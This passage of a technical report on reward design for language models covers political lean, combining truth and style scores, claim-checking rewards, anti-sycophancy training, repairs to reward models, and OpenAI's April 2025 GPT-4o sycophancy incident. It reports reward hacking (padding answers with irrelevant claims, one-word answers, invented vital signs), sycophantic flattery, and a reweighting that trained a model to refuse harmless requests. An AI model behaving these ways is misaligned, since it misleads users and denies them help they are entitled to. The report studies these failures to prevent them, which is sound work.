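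These results make it more plausible that the political lean Fulay and colleagues found came from pretraining. Their machine-written facts supplied only about 2,000 pairs, far too few to remove an inherited preference if political values behave like agency and communion. But Christian and colleagues did not test Pythia or political lean, and the differences they found between model families do not line up with left and right. On questions about the greatest thing, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while Llama-based ones ranked fairness and authority higher. Liberals tend to stress care and fairness, and conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity, so each family favored some values associated with each side.

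### Whether the lean is a fault

People disagree about whether a left lean needs correcting. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. He reasons that an honest model rejects false claims about climate or vaccines, which he considers more common on the far right, and that the left emphasises avoiding harm and promoting fairness. On this view, forcing the model towards the centre would make it less truthful or more harmful.

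Hagendorff also describes a conservative objection that developers' aims leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, so even a model that meets those aims perfectly is not politically neutral. A conservative could add that what a reward model scores as true depends on its training data, and that the Pile contains about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, but their results are weak evidence that truth itself leans left. If the scores on labour unions showed that, the scores on taxation and the death penalty would also show that truth leans right on those topics. The left could make a similar complaint about Graham and colleagues' balanced economics data, which moved a model to the right. Facts can rule out some arguments for a policy, but how much to value equality, liberty or tradition remains a matter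 of taste in this report's sense.

However this dispute is resolved, removing value judgements from the labels may not remove them from the reward model. Christian and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models learned from the same labels and still differed in their values. Training two base models on the same data would show which preferences depend on the base model, but not which ones both share. To find the shared preferences, a developer needs pairs of opposing political statements, neither of which contains a false claim.

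Researchers should report the results by topic, because opposite leans can cancel out in an average. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for topic-level results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that, across 24 models, higher benchmark scores went with less racial and religious stereotyping but not with less gender stereotyping.

Even a slight political lean in the scores can matter once a language model trains on them. Suppose a model gives left-leaning and right-leaning answers equally often, and the left-leaning ones score 0.05 points higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, weak training (k = 1) raises the left-leaning share to 51%, and training ten times as strong raises it to 62%.

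## Training with separate signals for truth and taste

A training algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so a developer who has scored truth and style separately still has to combine the two scores. How the developer combines them can determine which answer scores higher overall.

### Combining two scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose the reward is twice the share of an answer's claims that are true, plus a style score from 0 to 1. A plain answer whose claims are all true and whose style score is 0.2 earns 2.2. A polished answer with 70% true claims and a style score of 0.9 earns 2.3, so training favours the less accurate answer. If a model initially gives both answers equally often, weak training (k = 1) raises the polished answer's share to 52% under Shapira and colleagues' formula, and strong training (k = 10) raises it to 73%.

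Any truth weight above 2.33 would put the plain answer first. But smaller differences in truth need larger weights to outweigh style. For one false claim in 20 to always outweigh style, the weight has to exceed 20. Style then matters little unless two answers are almost equally accurate.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an AI agent, describes a reward that added together five terms, one of which was correctness. This reward produced better behaviour than correctness alone. But the other terms rewarded things like avoiding redundant steps, and it is often easier for a model to look like a good agent than to be right. The model will then earn the easier points and become less accurate. Style points are probably easy to earn too, because a model can make any answer sound warm without knowing the facts.

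A developer could instead reject any answer in which fewer than 95% of the claims are true and rank the rest by style. The table compares this threshold with the sum and with a product, using a third answer that contains a few errors.

| Answer | True claims | Style | Weighted sum | Threshold, then style | Truth × (1 + style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Polished | 70% | 0.9 | 2.30 | Rejected | 1.33 |
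| Nearly accurate | 96% | 0.6 | 2.52 | 0.6 | 1.54 |

The threshold puts the plain answer ahead of the polished one, but it doesn't penalize errors in answers above the cutoff, so the nearly accurate answer still wins. It also gives a model no reason to improve from 10% to 90% true claims, since both fail. A developer can fix the second problem by rewarding each failing answer with its share of true claims and each passing answer with 1 plus its style score. The polished answer then gets 0.7 and the plain one 1.2.

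A threshold also needs an accurate fact-checker. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten. An answer with 20 claims, all true, passes a 95% threshold only if the checker rejects at most one of them. This happens 39% of the time, so most fully accurate answers of that length would fail.

The product in the table is a softer rule, but it still favours the polished answer. Squaring the share of true claims would reverse the order, giving the polished answer 0.93 and the plain one 1.20. Products work better when correctness is all or nothing. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, multiplies its score for the reasoning steps by the correctness of the final answer. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for formatting, while a right one earns at least 0.25. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that products and thresholds are equivalent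 for all-or-nothing rewards. In its experiments, thresholds did worse with graded rewards and led to overly short answers.

### When the style term punishes correct answers

A reward that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one can still train a model to give some correct answers less often. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm samples 16 answers to a prompt and makes each one more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

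If eight of the 16 answers are correct and half of those are short, the average reward is 0.375, and training makes the long correct answers more likely. If 12 are correct and half of those are short, the average is 0.5625, and training makes the long correct answers less likely, although nothing is wrong with them. This reversal happens once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct. In that project, training made every correct derivation longer than 1,240 tokens less likely.

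When two true answers differ only in taste, a developer may want the style term to rank the one in the more popular style higher. The term does harm when it penalises something accuracy depends on, such as a caveat or a reasoning step. A developer could limit the harm by comparing styles only within pairs of true answers that make the same claims.

Running RLHF last, as Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe does, separates the signals in time, but RLHF can still undo some of what the model learned in earlier stages.

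### Applying personal taste after the facts

A single style score can't reflect differences in taste between users. A developer could apply the same truth check for all users, then choose among the answers that pass according to each user's taste. If two parents asked when smallpox was declared eradicated, one who likes warmth would get a warm answer and one who prefers bluntness would get a blunt one, but both would get the correct year, 1980.

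The taste scores have to come from pairs in which both answers are equally accurate. If a user misremembers a 1980 event as happening in 1977 and rejects every answer that gives the correct year, a model trained on all of that user's choices will learn the false belief as if it were a taste. Taste is also hard to estimate from a few choices, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights in two real datasets. If users can choose a tone in a settings menu, the model doesn't have to infer that preference from their choices between answers.

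Claims that the evidence has not settled need a separate rule. If a model used each user's taste to determine whether to credit compulsory vaccination with defeating smallpox, users would receive different history depending on their politics. The model could instead include the uncertainty in every answer and adapt only the wording to each user's taste.

### Rewards that check claims

To score the truth of a long answer, a program can split it into single claims, search for evidence on each one and count how many the evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods that use this or a similar check. If T is the number of claims and S the number supported, the rewards work as follows:

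- FLAME ranks answers to factual prompts by S / T and answers to other prompts by how well they follow instructions.
- FactAlign combines S / T with the number of supported claims, and counts an answer as desirable if it beats the model's own average.
- FactGRPO uses S / (1 + T), with optional bonuses for detail and for relevance as judged by a language model.
- KnowRL's main term gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.
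- FAITH first estimates whether the model knows the answer, then gives between −2 and 2 points depending on that estimate.

A model can exploit each kind of formula. An answer with one safe claim scores 100% on S / T. Padding also raises scores. If an answer about smallpox makes four claims, one of them the false date, adding 16 true but irrelevant claims raises S / T from 75% to 95% and S / (1 + T) from 0.60 to 0.90 without correcting the date. With KnowRL's points, a model that has a chance p of being right expects 3p − 1 points from answering, so it should decline unless it is at least two-thirds sure. That threshold may suit medical questions better than trivia.

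Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods. They tested it on short questions, including TruthfulQA, and on longer tasks such as writing biographies.

| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
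| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method made the model substantially more factual. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because its model had learned to give one-word answers. Its training targets were short, and its reward model accepted any prediction that appeared in the reference answer, so a single word could earn the reward. On another test, SimpleQA, FLAME's model did better on the questions it attempted, but it attempted fewer, and its overall accuracy did not rise.

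The researchers found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But the evidence that training caused this padding is weak. The FactGRPO model's biographies contained about 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims each, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On general instructions, the FactGRPO model averaged 4.4 and the untrained model 4.0. This training run had a tenth of the published number of steps, and a longer one might produce more padding because the reward doesn't penalize it.

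Checking claims also reduced general quality somewhat. A separate, larger reproduction of FLAME improved factual accuracy in biographies, as the original paper reported. But on general requests, its model won only 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, down from 51.2% in the original paper. Using separate rewards for factual and other prompts therefore did not protect helpfulness.

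The scores depend heavily on the evidence the checker finds, because it counts a true claim as false if it retrieves no source for it. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a much larger change than most of the training methods produced. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward built on such a checker would often penalize true statements, especially obscure ones.

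These results come from one small model, with one training run per method and smaller budgets than the original projects used. Claim-checking may still work at a larger scale. A developer who tries it should at least report relevance, the number of claims and the rate of declined questions alongside accuracy, because each of the failures above shows up in one of these three measures.

### One formula for facts and another for opinions

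Another approach changes the reward according to the type of question. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used it to reduce sycophancy. For each of 800 topics, they wrote a question and two passages of evidence for opposite positions. One question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage described a successful Finnish trial, and the other gave estimates of what a basic income would cost and how it would affect work. The user then endorsed a basic income, writing as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. A model should follow whichever passage it is given, whoever the user claims to be.

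The reward has five terms. A small language model computes most of them by judging whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.

- *Resistance* (P) is high if the answer does not contradict the one the model gave with the same passage and no pressure.
- *Context* (C) is high if the answer follows from that unpressured answer.
- *Position* (S) applies when the passage contradicts the user, and is high if the answer takes the passage's side.
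- *Agreement* (G) is high if the answer hedges or supports the user's opinion.
- *Correctness* (Q) applies only to mathematics and physics.

With constants α, β, γ, δ and ε as weights, the two rewards are

factual: αQ + βC + γP + εS − δG

subjective: (α + γ)P + βC + εS − δG

On subjective questions, the weight on correctness moves to resistance, so the model earns more for keeping its position and nothing for being right.

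After training, five models gave in less often when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the training data did not include this kind of pressure. The rate fell by 16 to 17 percentage points for every model, including a drop from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but all five still gave in more than half the time. They also became less inclined to praise a text because the user had written it. The training did not help when a model had to challenge the premise of a question or a user's moral framing.

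The correctness term is weaker than its name suggests because it uses the same formula as the context term. It compares an answer with the one the model gives without social pressure, without checking either against a source. When a physics question comes with two opposing passages, at most one can be right, but the term rewards the model for following either. The term therefore mostly separates evidence in the prompt from social pressure. To make it reward truth, a developer would have to use a verified answer for the comparison instead.

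The smaller results also need caution. Llama 3.1's sensitivity to pressure on factual questions rose slightly, from 0.0297 to 0.0312, although the paper reports a fall for every model. After training, its scores for factual questions and opinions are identical, which suggests a copying error or pooled data. The main comparison was with the original models, not with models trained on the same examples using one overall preference score. However, there is reasonable evidence that the separate terms affect different behaviours, because the behaviours that got worse depended on which term the researchers removed. Without the agreement penalty, for example, hedging and agreement rose sharply while the other measures barely changed.

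### Repairing an existing reward model

Many developers start with a reward model that already favours some style. They can add training pairs, change its internal activations or reweight its original data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made additional training pairs from existing ones in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model on the preferred answer against this altered version. The model's disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and its scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The gains were largest for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points).

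On flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and on lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. The altered answer also loses in every new pair, which teaches a model that the feature is bad in general. A developer should first measure whether a reward model favours a feature more than people do, and add pairs only if it does.

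Fein and colleagues changed activations instead, which needs no retraining. To remove a bias, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the bias's direction:

new activations = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the list of activations, p is the direction and α sets how much to remove. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing directions for stated confidence had less predictable effects. At full strength, removal doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where confidence had carried useful information. As with agreement, removing a direction is risky when it carries both a bias and useful information.

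In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted 74,508 training pairs. They estimated how each pair affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, chose weights meant to trade accuracy on easy comparisons for accuracy on hard ones, and retrained the model. In a second version, they set separate targets for each subject area. The table shows the change in percentage points.

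| Comparison | One set of targets | Separate targets by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: wrong answer in fuller style | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| Normal: same style | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Easy: right answer in fuller style | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

Results on the normal comparisons hardly changed, so the reward model relied less on style but did not get better at detecting errors. The targets also came from RM-Bench, so the gains on that benchmark partly reflect fitting to the test.

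As a side effect, the first version lowered accuracy in easy comparisons by 44 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as a source of length bias and reduced their weights, often below zero. A negative weight swaps the winner and loser, so some of these pairs trained the model to refuse. Restoring their original weights reduced the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on hard comparisons.

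Swapping labels is especially risky for factual corrections. The first version swapped 5.3% of all pairs and the second 18.1%, without checking why raters chose as they did. If a longer answer won because it was true, swapping the label trains the model to favor the false one. A developer could exempt every pair whose correction a fact-checker has confirmed.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 GPU-hours, although the weights could be reused. Reusing them raised scores on hard comparisons by 13.6 to 16.0 points in two other sizes of the same model, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. SteerRM, a method that needs less compute, suppresses formatting features while the reward model runs. In its best main result, it raised scores on hard comparisons by 10.3 points and lowered scores on easy ones by 5.5.

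### Choosing which answers to fact-check

All three repairs reduce the influence of style, but a reward model that lacks a fact, such as when smallpox ended, needs factual labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that labelling a random sample of answers is a poor use of them. In that study, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and 3.1% of its answers were wrong. Optimising the model for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%.

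The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the truth for selected answers. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right and few labels fell on the falsehoods that the judge overrated. The researchers also tried sampling from the model as it would be after training on the faulty judge, giving extra weight to its rarer answers. With 256 labels on answers chosen that way, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

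The trivia test allowed only two answers per question and computed the effect of training exactly, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But a more realistic test on medical notes gave a similar result. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, so the model could earn a higher reward by inventing them. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. When these came from the untrained model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the new method chose them, the share was 1.0%. Another language model, not a doctor, identified the invented vital signs.

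Before the main training run, a developer can train a model briefly against the current reward model, see which answers become more common, and send those to fact-checkers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a weighted combination can fail in a product. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

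OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Fresher data and changes to memory may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

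OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose an honest correction beats a flattering reply by 1 point on the primary signal and loses by 1.5 points on user feedback. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the correction leads by 0.25 points. At 55%, the flattering reply leads by about 0.13, though the scores on each signal are the same. A thumbs-down has the same defect as a preference label, because a user may press it to report an error or to reject an unwelcome truth.

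OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, but the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that had become part of the reward, so it was unlikely to show that the reward was wrong. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called a mistake. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday after release and restored the earlier version of the model over the next day or so.

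OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, could now block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities.

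Letting users choose a personality removes some matters of taste from the shared reward. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up when users tire of flattery or see the results of bad advice. But it can't replace fact-checking, because a parent who never learns that 1977 was the wrong year has no reason to become dissatisfied.
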